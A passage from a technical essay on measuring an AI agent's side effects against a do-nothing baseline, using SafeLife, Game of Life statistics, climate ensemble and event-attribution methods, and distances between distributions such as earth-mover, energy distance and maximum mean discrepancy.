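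These figures are averages over many runs, whereas SafeLife uses a single run. In about 37% of runs with a 1,000-step window, nobody replaces the vase in time, so the share is 1. In about 10%, somebody replaces it within 100 steps, so the share is 0.1 or less. Two robots that broke identical vases could therefore easily get very different scores.

A designer could add up the broken steps instead of averaging them. In a long window, the expected total approaches 1,000 steps for the vase and 10 for the grass, so temporary damage no longer vanishes. But the total for permanent damage grows without limit, so someone still has to decide when to stop counting. In a random environment, the chance differences between two runs would also add up.

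Recovery can take longer in a larger environment. *Cellular Automata*, an overview of grid-based systems like the Game of Life, reports that larger randomly filled boards take longer to settle, and suggests that activity on an infinite board would never end. A window of 1,000 steps may be ample for SafeLife's 26 by 26 boards but too short for larger ones.

### How a harmless touch can look like a large effect

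A single run can also produce the opposite error, a large apparent effect where there was little or none. This happens when chance determines which of several permanent outcomes the environment reaches.

A simple example is a random walk that moves one place left or right with equal probability and stops for good when it reaches either end of its range. *Lecture 15*, a set of notes on the ergodic theorem, uses such a walk to show how ergodicity can fail. Suppose the range is 0 to 10, the walk starts at 5, and an agent nudges it to 6. The agent's real effect is to raise the chance of finishing at 10 from 50% to 60%.

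If we compare one run with the agent and one without, each long enough to reach an end, the measured effect is zero when they finish at the same end and as large as possible when they finish at opposite ends. The chance of opposite ends is $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.6=0.5$. It would also be 0.5 if the agent had done nothing, or if it had carried the walk straight to 10. We therefore can't tell from one pair of runs whether the agent had no effect, a small one or a decisive one, and a longer window does not help.

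In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) calls a system transitive if it has only one possible set of long-run statistics, and intransitive if it has two or more. In an intransitive system, chance may determine which set prevails forever. Lorenz notes that both kinds occur in laboratory experiments with rotating fluids that behave somewhat like the atmosphere, but nobody knew at the time which kind the real climate was.

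The outcome can be just as uncertain in a deterministic system. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) describes a model of connected nerve cells that settles into one of two long-run patterns. The boundary between the starting states that lead to each pattern is fractal, which means it stays intricate at every scale. Near such a boundary, a tiny disturbance can change which pattern the system settles into.

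*Asymmetric coupling of nonchaotic Rulkov neurons* (2024) measures how severe this problem can be in a similar model. If the start is uncertain by $\epsilon$, the uncertainty about which pattern will follow is proportional to $\epsilon^u$. An ordinary smooth boundary has $u=1$, so measuring the start ten times more precisely makes the outcome ten times less uncertain. In one two-dimensional slice of the model's starting states, $u$ was about 0.314, and the same improvement required measuring the start about 1,500 times more precisely. In a four-dimensional region, $u$ was about 0.037, and the measurement had to be about $10^{27}$ times more precise. For starts in that region, no realistic measurement could establish which pattern would have followed if an agent had done nothing.

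### Are still lifes and oscillators trivially ergodic?

Wainwright and Eckersley describe still lifes and oscillators as "trivially ergodic", which is true of a single run from an exactly known start but not of the set of runs that could follow from an uncertain start. If two different still lifes are both possible, a run that settles into one will never visit the other, so a time window taken after it settles won't show that the other was possible.

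Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025), in *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, provide the numbers to test this, although they were studying how lifelike complexity arises rather than side effects. In their version of the Game of Life, any cell can flip at random between dead and alive, but so rarely that the board always settles before the next flip. They can therefore ignore what happens in between and treat the settled patterns as the states of a Markov process. To find the transition probabilities, they flip each cell of a settled pattern in turn and run the ordinary rules until the board settles again.

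Suppose someone recorded a 5-by-5 board with wrapped edges that contains only a 2-by-2 block, but got one cell wrong, with each of the 25 cells equally likely to be the mistake. The do-nothing outcome would be a block for nine of the possible mistakes (36%), an empty board for eight (32%), a ring of eight cells called a pond for four (16%), and a five-cell pattern called a boat for four (16%). All four outcomes are permanent under the ordinary rules. Two such records with independent mistakes would lead to different kinds of outcome about 72% of the time.

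The small board exaggerates the problem. On a 26 by 26 board containing only a block, a flipped cell would die without effect unless it was within two cells of the block, so at most 36 of the 676 flips could matter. A crowded board would have many more sensitive places. But the figures understate the problem for SafeLife in one respect, because Vidunas and Vaicekauskas count patterns as the same if they differ only by a shift, rotation or reflection, while SafeLife records each position separately.

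The number of possible outcomes also grows quickly with board size. Starting from a block and flipping one cell at a time, Vidunas and Vaicekauskas reached 9 kinds of non-empty settled pattern on the 5 by 5 board, 305 on an 8 by 8 board and 513,875 on a 10 by 10 board.

SafeLife's level design avoids most of this trouble. Each level starts from an exactly known state, and its green patterns are already still or oscillating, so without spawners the do-nothing outcome is certain. In levels with spawners, fences stop the random yellow growth from reaching the green patterns. Without the fences, that growth might destroy a green pattern in one do-nothing run and miss it in another. "Trivially ergodic" is therefore a fair description of these prepared boards, but it would not fit a board whose starting state was known only approximately, or one that was still changing chaotically when the agent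 arrived.

If the random flips continue forever, the original difficulty returns, because every board eventually becomes empty, with or without an agent, and every side effect then measures zero. The empty board is the only outcome Vidunas and Vaicekauskas found to be permanent under continuing flips. It survives them because a lone cell that flips to life dies at once. On the 10 by 10 board, once the surviving patterns have settled into their typical proportions, about 8.7% of flips lead to the empty board, so a pattern lasts about 11 flips on average. A little continuing noise is enough to reduce many permanent outcomes to one, but this may take far longer than any window a designer would use.

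### Rare events outside the window

Even if there is only one region, a window can miss events that matter. Suppose a flood has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step and leaves lasting damage. A window of 1,000 steps contains a flood about 9.5% of the time, so there is a 17% chance that exactly one of two independent windows contains a flood. If the flood is in the agent's window, the comparison attributes the damage to the agent. A comparison that measures only the size of the difference also penalises the agent when the flood is in the baseline window.

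The problem is worse if a few large events do most of the damage. Creutz's *Cellular automata and self-organized criticality* discusses a simulated sandpile in which added grains set off avalanches of every size. The probability that an avalanche involves $s$ topplings falls off roughly as $s^{-1.07}$. If sizes ranged from one toppling to a million, about 11% of avalanches would exceed 100,000 topplings, and they would account for about 88% of all topplings. A window containing ten avalanches would have a 32% chance of missing all of these large ones, and a baseline taken from such a window would be far too low.

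Something similar may happen in the Game of Life. Creutz describes experiments that measured how long disturbances lasted after gliders hit settled boards. They covered 25,000 disturbances on a 512 by 512 board and 6,000 on a board twice as wide. The durations varied widely, with a hint of the same kind of law as in the sandpile, but he calls the evidence limited and the question controversial. *Phase transitions in a conservative Game of Life* (2021) reports that the game seems to be slightly below the critical point, which would make very large disturbances rarer than such a law predicts. Either way, SafeLife's small boards limit how far a disturbance could spread.

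Slow switching between modes causes the same kind of error. Lorenz calls a system "almost intransitive" if it can keep one set of statistics for a long time but not forever, and mentions the conjecture that ice ages and the warmer periods between them are an example. Suppose an environment switches between two such modes with probability 0.0001 per step. It is ergodic, so the theorem applies, but about 90% of 1,000-step windows contain only one mode, so a window that looks steady may be a poor sample. Lorenz concluded that the more persistent such conditions are, the longer a simulation has to be to represent long-term behavior.

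### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to restart the environment many times and record how often each outcome occurs. In the random walk, telling a 60% chance from a 50% chance takes about 200 runs with the nudge and 200 without, which makes the difference about two standard errors. With windows of the same length, this takes 200 times as much computing as SafeLife's single pair of runs. Runs that reach a permanent still state need less, because one recorded state can replace 1,000.

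A designer who restarts the do-nothing walk from 5 many times also has to rerun the agent from the start. Suppose the designer instead continues only from the state the agent left behind in one run. If the agent did nothing and the walk had already reached 10, every continuation stays at 10, while half of the do-nothing runs finish at 0. The idle agent would then appear to have shifted the probabilities by 50 percentage points. Rerunning the agent avoids this error, and the result describes what the agent's policy tends to do rather than what it did on one occasion.

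Outside a simulator, restarting may be impossible. For example, a real warehouse fire can't be rerun 200 times to see how it would have spread. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that theoretical guarantees for learning agents often assume periodic resets, which may not be available where the stakes are high.

In a deterministic environment, restarting from the same state gives the same run every time, so the designer has to disturb the start slightly. The disturbances should match the real uncertainty about the start. If they are too large, the baseline will include damage that could not have happened. On the 5 by 5 board, flipping one random cell empties the board 32% of the time. If the board was known exactly, the block would certainly have survived, and an agent that destroyed it would be blamed too little under a baseline built from such flips.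 Near a highly fractal boundary, the exact size of the disturbances matters much less. With $u=0.037$, making them a thousand times smaller reduces the uncertainty about the outcome by only about 23%.

A third method is to find the regions, take a time average within each, and weight it by the probability $q_C$ that a do-nothing run ends in region $C$:

$$\bar\rho_\alpha(x)=\sum_C q_C\,\rho_{\alpha,C}(x).$$

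For the board with one wrong cell, the outcomes have 4, 0, 8 and 5 live cells, so the weighted average is $0.36\times4+0.32\times0+0.16\times8+0.16\times5=3.52$. A single run would have given 0, 4, 5 or 8. The method saves computation because each region needs only one window, however many runs end there. But the designer still has to estimate the probabilities, usually from restarts, and recognise when two runs are in the same region.

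Regions are easy to recognise on a deterministic board. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas store the states of each run and stop when one repeats. This test does not work on a board with spawners, because nearly every state is new. A designer may be able to ignore most regions, however, unless one of them is a rare disaster. Although the 10 by 10 board has more than half a million settled patterns, the ten most common account for about 96% of the long-run probability among boards that have not yet emptied.

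The weighted average also hides the separate outcomes. If doing nothing leaves a vase whole or broken with equal probability, the average is half a broken vase, and both possible outcomes differ from it by half a vase.

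## Many runs instead of one, as climate science does it

Climate scientists routinely restart a simulation many times to find out how humanity's emissions of greenhouse gases and other pollutants have changed the climate. The do-nothing baseline is the climate that would have existed without those emissions. A single long run, as in SafeLife, would need far less computing, but it doesn't work when the climate keeps changing.

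### Why one run fails when conditions drift

Nothing outside a SafeLife board changes while the program records its 1,000 steps. But greenhouse gas concentrations rise from year to year, so the probabilities of summer weather in 2026 differ from those in 1976. The climate therefore has no stationary distribution for a single run to sample, and Birkhoff's theorem no longer applies. Werndl (2014) argues in *Definitions of climate and climate change under varying external conditions* that definitions of climate that hold external conditions constant risk being empirically void, because real conditions vary.

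Suppose the average of some quantity rises by 0.001 per step, and individual values scatter independently around it with a standard deviation of 1. If we estimate the average at step $t$ from the $n$ steps that follow, the random error is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, but there is also a bias of about $0.0005n$, because the middle of the window is $n/2$ steps too late. With 1,000 steps, the random error is only 0.03 but the bias is 0.5. The typical error is smallest with a window of about 126 steps, where it is still 0.11. If we instead record 1,000 separate runs at step $t$, there is no such bias, so the error is 0.03, and more runs reduce it further.

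Climate researchers therefore start many runs, called an ensemble, well before the date they want to study. They give all the runs the same changing conditions and record the state each one has reached on that date. If the runs began early enough, their spread no longer depends on where they started. The states they occupy on that date form a snapshot attractor, or pullback attractor. The share of runs in each part of the attractor gives a probability distribution, which serves the same purpose as the stationary distribution but changes from one date to the next.

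Drótos, Bódai and Tél (2015), in *Probabilistic Concepts in a Changing Climate*, demonstrate this with a small model that Lorenz published in 1984. Its three variables are the strength of the westerly winds and two modes of storm activity. The temperature contrast between equator and pole drives the model. They kept this contrast steady for 100 years, apart from seasonal changes, and then lowered it gradually for 150 years. They followed a million runs, and after about five years the starting states no longer affected the distribution of the runs.

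During the steady century, the average wind across all the runs stayed constant. But in one run, the average over the preceding 30 years rose from 0.6 to 0.9 between years 50 and 90, which an observer with only that run might have mistaken for climate change. Once the contrast began to fall, the 30-year averages of three runs neither followed the average across all the runs nor agreed with one another. The seasons don't cause this problem, because a researcher can compare the same day of every year.

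A million runs were more than necessary to estimate the averages. With 100 runs, the average was typically off by about 10% of the ensemble's standard deviation, as the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rule for independent runs predicts.

Drótos, Bódai and Tél (2016), in *Quantifying Nonergodicity in Nonautonomous Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, measured the gap between the two kinds of average. For a quantity $\varphi$ and a window of length $\tau$ centred on time $t$, they define the mismatch

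$$\delta_\tau(t)=A_\tau(\varphi(t))-A_\mu(\varphi(t)),$$

where $A_\tau$ is the time average along one run and $A_\mu$ is the ensemble average at time $t$. Every run gives a different mismatch. The average mismatch over all runs is the bias, and its standard deviation is the spread. The average size of the mismatch, ignoring its sign, is the ergodicity deficit. This is the error that someone with only one run should expect.

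In the steady climate, the bias was zero for every window, and the spread shrank as $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. In year 76 of the changing climate, the bias for one of the storm variables reached about 0.2 for a 25-year window and about 0.25 for longer ones. These biases are large for a variable whose ensemble average usually moved within a band 0.5 wide. The ergodicity deficit stayed close to the larger of the bias and the spread. Short windows therefore had large errors from chance, long windows had large errors from drift, and no window in between gave a small error. Centring the window would have removed the bias if the ensemble average had changed linearly, but the average responded irregularly to the steady fall in temperature contrast.

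A three-equation model is far simpler than the real climate, but *Probabilistic Concepts in Intermediate-Complexity Climate Models*, by Márfy and colleagues, reaches the same conclusion with a more realistic model. A single run was again not enough to measure the climate's internal variability.

### What the ensemble should hold fixed

In a full climate model, five years is too short for the effects of the starting conditions to fade. They fade within weeks in the atmosphere but can last several thousand years in the deep ocean. Runs short enough to be practical will therefore share some of their ocean's history.

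Drótos and colleagues suggested in 2015 that this can be an advantage. Someone asking about the twenty-first century does not want a distribution that includes ice ages. They proposed starting the runs with widely different values for the fast variables but chosen values for the slow ones, so the resulting distribution is conditional on the slow part of the system. Drótos (2025) also refines the definition of climate by making its distribution conditional, and calls uniqueness the most important requirement for such a distribution.

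The designer of a warehouse robot has to make a similar choice. The do-nothing distribution should probably let deliveries and foot traffic vary but keep the building's actual layout. Stock levels are harder to classify because they change over weeks. Each factor the designer fixes narrows the baseline, which can end up too narrow or too broad.

An ensemble can also split into groups, as in the example of the vase that was either whole or broken. *The Snowball Earth transition in a climate model with drifting parameters* (2019) follows 125 runs of a planet's climate under the same slow change in conditions. Some runs freeze over and the others stay warm, so almost none has the average temperature of the whole ensemble. The paper therefore also gives a separate average for each group.

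### Thirty Earths that differ by rounding error

A large ensemble is a set of runs of one climate model with the same external conditions but slightly different starting states. Kay, Deser and colleagues (2015), in *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project*, ran 30 simulations to 2100. For 28 of them, they copied the first run's state on 1 January 1920 and randomly changed the air temperatures by about $10^{-14}$ degrees, roughly the computer's rounding error. All 30 used the same historical emissions up to 2005 and the same high-emissions scenario afterwards, so any difference between them came from chaos.

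Every run warmed by about 5°C between 1920 and 2100, with a spread of only about 0.4°C. So global averages depend fairly little on the starting conditions. But the runs all started with nearly the same ocean state, so the spread leaves out any variation that a different ocean state would have caused.

Kay and colleagues also ran the model for 1,500 years with conditions held at their 1850 values. Because almost nothing drifted, they could treat this run as a sample from a stationary distribution, much as SafeLife does with its window. Even with conditions fixed, 20-year trends in global temperature ranged from −0.2 to +0.2°C per decade. A researcher who compared one 20-year stretch with another could mistake a trend of that size for an effect of emissions.

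Regional trends vary much more. Deser and Phillips (2022), in *A Range of Outcomes*, used 100 runs of a newer version of the model to study European winters from 1972 to 2021. All the runs had the same emissions. Most showed moderate warming over most of the continent, but in some, parts of Europe warmed by more than 1°C per decade, or over 5°C in total. Deser and Phillips treat the observed record as one more member of such an ensemble, so even a perfect model may not reproduce the winters Europe actually had.

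The number of runs a researcher needs depends on the quantity being studied. According to Deser and Phillips, a few runs can reveal the effect of emissions on the heat stored in the ocean, while detecting changes in atmospheric circulation or in extremes of temperature and rainfall may take 20 to 30. Detecting a change in the variability itself may take more. The 30-run ensemble and its control runs used over 17 million core hours, where a core hour is one hour of work by a single processor core.

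### How event attribution works

An ensemble average shows what emissions do to the climate in general. People more often ask about a particular disaster, such as the European heatwave of 2003. Stott, Stone and Allen (2004), in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, estimated how far human influence had raised the risk of such a summer. The method has four steps:

1. Define the event by a threshold. Stott and colleagues chose a mean summer temperature over a large part of Europe that 2003 had exceeded but no other year since records began in 1851.
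2. Simulate the climate with human emissions, and find the probability $P_1$ of passing the threshold.
3. Simulate it without them, and find the corresponding probability $P_0$.
4. Compare the two probabilities.

The comparison takes two forms. The probability ratio is $P_1/P_0$. The fraction of attributable risk, as the United Nations climate panel, the IPCC (2007), defines it, is

$$\mathrm{FAR}=1-\frac{P_0}{P_1}.$$

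Suppose 40 of 1,000 simulated summers pass the threshold with emissions and 10 of 1,000 without. The ratio is 4, and the attributable fraction is 75%. Because the second count is small, the 95% range for the ratio runs from about 2 to 8, even with 2,000 simulated summers in total.

For 2003, Stott and colleagues concluded with more than 90% confidence that human influence had at least doubled the risk. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives their central estimate of the risk ratio as 4, with a range from 2 to 10. This corresponds to an attributable fraction of 75%, with a range from 50% to 90%.

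A recent example is the Australian heatwave of January 2026. *Climate change eclipses La Niña cooling in Australia to drive extreme heatwave* (2026), by the climate science group World Weather Attribution, combines observations with climate models. It estimates that a three-day spell this hot now occurs about once every 5 years, and that climate change made such events about 5 times more likely and 1.6°C hotter. Without climate change, then, they would have occurred about once every 25 years, and the attributable fraction is 80%. The models showed a smaller change than the observations did, so the ratio depends partly on how the group weighted the two, and nobody can check it by observing an Australia without emissions.

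Ratios become unstable when the event almost never happens in the do-nothing world. ClimaMeter (2026) reports that World Weather Attribution found heat like that of June 2026 in Europe would have been "virtually impossible" in June 1976. If none of 1,000 do-nothing runs passes a threshold, the true probability could still be as high as about 0.3%. If $P_1$ is 5%, the ratio is then probably above 17, but we can't tell whether it is 20 or 2,000. The June comparison also uses the climate of 1976 as its baseline, which already included the effects of a century of industrial emissions, so it measures only the change over 50 years and the full human effect may be larger.

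Extreme rainfall is harder to attribute to climate change than extreme heat. According to MIA's *Climate change made extreme weather more likely in 2025*, World Weather Attribution studied 22 extreme events from that year in depth and found that climate change had made 17 of them more likely or more severe. The results for the other five, all cases of extreme rainfall, were inconclusive.

### What the attributable fraction leaves open

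The attributable fraction is calculated from $P_1$ and $P_0$, which come from fresh draws of the weather. A fraction of 75% therefore does not give the probability that the 2003 heatwave would have failed to happen without emissions, because that depends on the chance variations in the weather that actually occurred. It also does not mean that emissions supplied three quarters of the heat.

The attributable fraction is still a lower bound on the same-luck probability. Let $q$ be the probability that the same luck in the weather would produce a heatwave both with and without emissions. If a heatwave has occurred with emissions, the same-luck probability that it would not have occurred without them is $1-q/P_1$. Since $q$ is at most $P_0$, this probability is at least $1-P_0/P_1$, the attributable fraction. The two are equal under monotonicity, which means that emissions never prevent a heatwave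 that would otherwise have happened.

That assumption is hard to believe in a chaotic atmosphere, because a century of changed conditions rearranges all the weather. Some heatwaves would have occurred only in the world without emissions. Park's butterfly is the extreme case, because its flap has an attributable fraction of zero even for a tornado that almost certainly would not have happened without it.

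Stott and colleagues decline to answer the same-luck question. They call it "ill-posed" to ask whether human influence caused the European heatwave in a simple deterministic sense, because almost any such event might have occurred by chance in an unmodified climate (quoted in Inkstain's *European Heat Wave*, 2004).

### Holding the weather fixed

In studies often called storylines, other researchers keep the weather that occurred and change only the background climate. Leach, Ermis and colleagues do this with weather forecasts in *Forecast-based attribution*, using the model that the European weather centre ECMWF runs for its daily forecasts. To represent the actual world, they use a forecast that starts shortly before a heatwave and predicts it correctly. For the do-nothing world, they lower the carbon dioxide, adjust the state of the ocean to match, and run the forecast again. They have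 applied the method to heatwaves, a British storm and flooding in Pakistan.

A second version looks for similar weather in the past. LSCE's *Climate change amplified the exceptional March 2026 North America heatwave* (2026) describes a study that compared days with similar atmospheric circulation in 1950–1987 and 1988–2025. If the circulation is the same but the later days are hotter, the study attributes the difference to climate change. This method needs no climate model, but close matches for an exceptional pattern may be rare, and the earlier period already had emissions.

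These methods ask what *this* weather would have been like in a cooler world. Stott and colleagues asked how often *any* weather would have produced so hot a summer. To see how the answers can differ, suppose that a threshold can be passed only under a stationary area of high pressure. Then

$$P(\text{heatwave})=P(\text{pattern})\times P(\text{heatwave}\mid\text{pattern}).$$

Suppose emissions make a heatwave 4 times as likely under a given weather pattern, raising its probability from 10% to 40%. But if they also reduce the probability of that pattern from 10% to 2%, the overall probability of a heatwave falls from 1% to 0.8%.

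Holding the weather pattern fixed keeps a study focused on the event people experienced. Carbon Brief's *How weather forecasts can spark a new kind of extreme-event attribution* points out that a climate-model study has to pool events that all count as heatwaves but may have become extreme for very different reasons. Forecast centres also run detailed models every day, so attribution could become quick, cheap and routine. But a study that fixes the pattern cannot detect any effect of emissions on the pattern. It also doesn't give the overall change in risk, which someone deciding how many hospital beds to provide would need.

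How much this matters depends on how strongly emissions affect circulation. Deser and Phillips report that in current models this effect is small outside the tropics compared with natural variation. If the models are right, fixing the circulation pattern loses little there.

The earlier the forecast starts, the less of the weather stays fixed. Both worlds have nearly the same weather if it starts two days before the event. With a start several weeks before, chaos has replaced the pattern by the time of the event, and the comparison approaches one between independent draws. The comparison also depends on what is changed besides carbon dioxide. In one case, a British winter heatwave, Leach and colleagues examined only the direct effect of carbon dioxide. A forecast that changes nothing else keeps the ocean warming that past emissions have already caused. The stepwise inaction baseline likewise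 keeps an agent's earlier effects, so it does not count the breaking of a vase that the agent has already set falling.

### What does not carry over to an agent

A climate scientist can restart the model as often as the computing budget allows, but most warehouses and streets have no simulator as thoroughly tested as a weather model.

Climate scientists also know exactly what to remove, because greenhouse gases in the large ensembles follow a fixed schedule that is the same in every run, whatever the weather. An agent responds to what it meets, so its actions differ from run to run. If a researcher replays one recorded list of actions in a hundred different simulated afternoons, the robot will reach for boxes that are not there. The agent's policy therefore has to choose the actions during each run.

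The effects may also be much smaller. The warming in Kay and colleagues' ensemble was more than ten times its spread, so even one run would have been enough to detect it. If a robot raises the chance of an accident from 10% to 11%, a researcher needs about 7,500 runs with the robot and 7,500 without it for the difference to equal two standard errors.

Climate science has one method for generating alternative histories of the real world, which cannot be rerun. Deser and Phillips describe this "observational large ensemble", which starts from about 100 years of measurements. Researchers subtract an estimate of the human effect, then shuffle the remaining variations in time while preserving their variance, persistence and spatial patterns. This produced 1,000 histories. In tests on simulated records, where the right answer was known, the method was accurate to within 10–20% at most locations.

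Warehouse operators with years of records from before the robot arrived could shuffle them in a similar way to estimate how much the warehouse's days vary without the robot. But shuffled records contain only the kinds of variation that occurred while someone was measuring, so if there was no fire in that time, none of the 1,000 histories would include one.

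## Measuring the distance from a distribution

A warehouse operator might run an ensemble of 100 simulated afternoons with a robot and 100 without it. To measure the robot's effect as a single number, the operator has to average the afternoons and compare them. The order matters because comparing individual afternoons first counts ordinary variation as an effect of the robot.

### Three orders of averaging

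Let $X$ be an outcome with the agent and $Y$ an independent do-nothing outcome, each a single number such as the temperature in a greenhouse. At least three quantities could describe how far apart they are:

- The expected distance, $E|X-Y|$, compares one run with one run and then averages over many such pairs.
- The distance between averages, $|E[X]-E[Y]|$, averages each set of runs and then compares the two results.
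- The distance between distributions compares the probabilities of all the outcomes.

A common choice for the distance between distributions is the earth-mover distance, which statisticians call the Wasserstein 1-distance. It treats each distribution as a heap of earth and finds the least work that would turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. In symbols,

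$$W(P,Q)=\min E|X-Y|,$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of $X$ and $Y$, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing the outcomes of one with the outcomes of the other.

Suppose the agent does nothing, so that both outcomes are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their difference has variance 2, so the expected distance between them is $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 1.13. If the agent instead raises every outcome by 0.5, the expected distance rises only to about 1.20. The earth-mover distance rises from 0 to 0.5, because the whole distribution shifts by 0.5. The table adds two cases in which the agent changes only the spread.

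| Agent's effect | Expected distance | Distance between averages | Earth-mover distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises every outcome by 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Doubles the standard deviation | 1.78 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Holds the outcome at exactly 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The 1.13 in the first row is a noise floor, the deviation measured even when the agent has done nothing. More runs would estimate it more precisely but would not lower it. A designer who uses one random do-nothing run as the baseline state in the penalty formula is measuring this quantity, one pair at a time. Another fault is that an agent that stops all variation scores lower than one that does nothing, as the last row shows.

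The distance between averages has no such floor, but it doesn't detect a change in spread alone. If a greenhouse's temperature swings twice as widely, its plants may die even though the average temperature is the same. The earth-mover distance detects all three changes because it is zero only when the distribution hasn't changed.

Any structural causal model pairs each actual outcome with the do-nothing outcomes that the same luck could have produced. The earth-mover distance uses the pairing with the least movement, so it is the smallest average same-luck change that any such model could imply. For the fair coin described earlier, the distance is 0, which agrees with model A. No distance between the two distributions could measure the changes under model B, because the distributions are identical.

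### SafeLife's formula

SafeLife averages over each of its two windows before comparing them. For each cell type $\alpha$, the fractions $\rho_\alpha(x)$ form two maps of cell density, one with the agent's effects and one without. Wainwright and Eckersley then find the earth-mover distance between the maps, treating cell density as the earth that is moved from place to place on the board.

The cost of moving one unit of density from $x$ to $y$ is

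$$d_x(x-y)=\tanh\!\left(\tfrac15\|x-y\|_1\right),$$

where $\|x-y\|_1$ is the Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps between the two positions. The function tanh rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off at 1. Moving a unit of density costs 0.20 for one step, 0.76 for five and 0.96 for ten. If one map contains more density than the other, each unit of the excess costs 1. The whole measure is therefore

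$$d_\alpha=\min_f\sum_{x,y}f(x,y)\,d_x(x-y)+\Big|\sum_x\rho^{\text{agent}}_\alpha(x)-\sum_x\rho^{\text{idle}}_\alpha(x)\Big|.$$

Here $f(x,y)$ is the amount of density that moves from $x$ to $y$, and the total amount moved equals the total density of the smaller map.

Suppose an agent destroys a green 2-by-2 block. Four cells that would have been alive throughout the window are now dead throughout, so the score is 4. If the block instead ends up one square to the right, the lowest-scoring plan moves its two left-hand cells two steps each, for a score of 0.76. If it ends up ten squares away, the score is about 3.8, almost the same as for destroying it.

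Wainwright and Eckersley call the measure "somewhat ad hoc", but they wanted a short move to count as a small change and creating an object to count the same as bringing one from far away. They also wanted random regions with similar densities to score as similar. They chose Manhattan distance because the agent can move only horizontally and vertically, though they don't think the choice matters much.

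A level's safety score is the distance for green cells. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses the measure to test attainable utility on SafeLife, and gives a rule of thumb that disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the score. The paper describes the measure as the distance between two configurations of green cells at the end of the run, and doesn't mention the averaging. Scores with and without averaging can differ for a pattern that is still changing when the run ends.

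### SafeLife's noise floor

In a deterministic level, the distance between two do-nothing windows is zero. In a stochastic level, Wainwright and Eckersley report that two do-nothing windows of 1,000 states differ by roughly 10% of the average number of stochastic cells. If a board has 50 such cells on average, the noise floor is about 5, which is more than the score for destroying a green block.

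This floor comes from errors in estimating the densities. The faster of the two model cells used earlier is alive a quarter of the time, and estimates of that fraction from two windows differ by about 0.03 on average. A distance counts both surpluses and shortages as positive amounts, so the errors on different parts of the board do not cancel. Unlike the 1.13 in the table, this floor shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample grows. A window of 4,000 states would reduce it to about 5%, and reaching 1% would take 100,000 states.

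The floor makes SafeLife's scores for yellow cells hard to interpret. Wainwright and Eckersley divide each side-effect score by its maximum potential value, which puts the floor for yellow cells at about 0.1. Agents trained without a penalty scored 0.09 on yellow cells, both when building patterns and when removing them. Another agent, which completed only 1% of its removal task and left the green cells almost untouched, scored 0.11. None of these scores is evidence that the agent disturbed the yellow patterns, although noise could hide a small disturbance. One penalised agent scored 0.91, which is far too high to be noise.

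The green scores mostly avoid this problem, because the fences keep random growth away from the green patterns.

### What density maps cannot show

Suppose a road junction has two traffic lights, each green half the time, and one is green whenever the other is red. If an agent rewires them so that both are green and then both red, each light is still green half the time. A measure that compares only how often each light is green would give a score of zero, although the junction has become deadly.

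SafeLife's maps have the same limitation. Two cells that always match can have the same densities as two that are always opposite. For a single cell that is either alive or dead, the density is the whole distribution, but the maps omit how the states of different cells are related and the order in which states occur. SafeLife ignores the order deliberately, as with the delayed blinker.

An earth-mover distance between distributions over whole states would detect the rewired lights. Before the change, the possible states are green–red and red–green, and afterwards they are green–green and red–red. Turning either old state into either new one requires changing one light, so the distance is 1 if each changed light counts as 1. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal also needs a comparison of this kind.

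### Energy distance

One way to detect such changes is to start with the expected distance and subtract the variation within each set of runs. Rizzo and Székely (2016), in *Energy distance*, define

$$D^2=2E\|X-Y\|-E\|X-X'\|-E\|Y-Y'\|,$$

where $X'$ and $Y'$ are fresh independent draws from the same distributions as $X$ and $Y$, and $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary straight-line distance. The energy distance is $D$, the square root of this quantity. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

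In the normal example, an idle agent gets $2\times1.13-1.13-1.13=0$. Raising every outcome by 0.5 gives $D^2=0.14$, doubling the standard deviation gives 0.18, and holding the outcome at 0 gives 0.47. The agent that stops all variation no longer looks better than the idle one. These values are not in the same units as the earth-mover distances, so a designer can compare them only with one another. Rizzo and Székely suggest dividing $D^2$ by $2E\|X-Y\|$ to get a number between 0 and 1.

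For the traffic lights, write green as 1 and red as 0. A state from the old junction and a state from the rewired one always differ in exactly one light, so the distance between them is 1. Two states from the same junction are identical half the time and differ in both lights half the time, when the distance is $\sqrt2$. This gives

$$D^2=2\times1-\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}-\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}\approx0.59.$$

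The blind spot returns if the distance is the number of lights that differ, which might seem a natural choice for a board of cells. Two states from the same junction then differ by 0 or 2, with an average of 1, and the formula gives $2-1-1=0$. For lights or cells that are either on or off, the number that differ is the square of the straight-line distance, and Rizzo and Székely point out that squared distances detect only differences in averages. They show that raising the straight-line distance to any power strictly between 0 and 2 avoids the problem.

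### Maximum mean discrepancy

Another approach is to look for a function $f$ whose average differs as much as possible between the two sets of outcomes. For the traffic lights, $f$ could be 1 when the lights match and 0 when they don't. Its average is 0 at the old junction and 1 at the rewired one. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define the maximum mean discrepancy as the largest such gap over a chosen class of functions $F$:

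$$\mathrm{MMD}=\sup_{f\in F}\big(E[f(X)]-E[f(Y)]\big).$$

The class has to be limited. If $f$ could be any function with values between 0 and 1, it could be 1 on exactly the states recorded in one sample and 0 everywhere else, and two do-nothing samples with no state in common would look completely different. Gretton and colleagues therefore use smooth functions that they build from a kernel, $k(x,y)$, which is a score for how similar two states are. The largest gap then has a simple formula:

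$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=E[k(X,X')]+E[k(Y,Y')]-2E[k(X,Y)].$$

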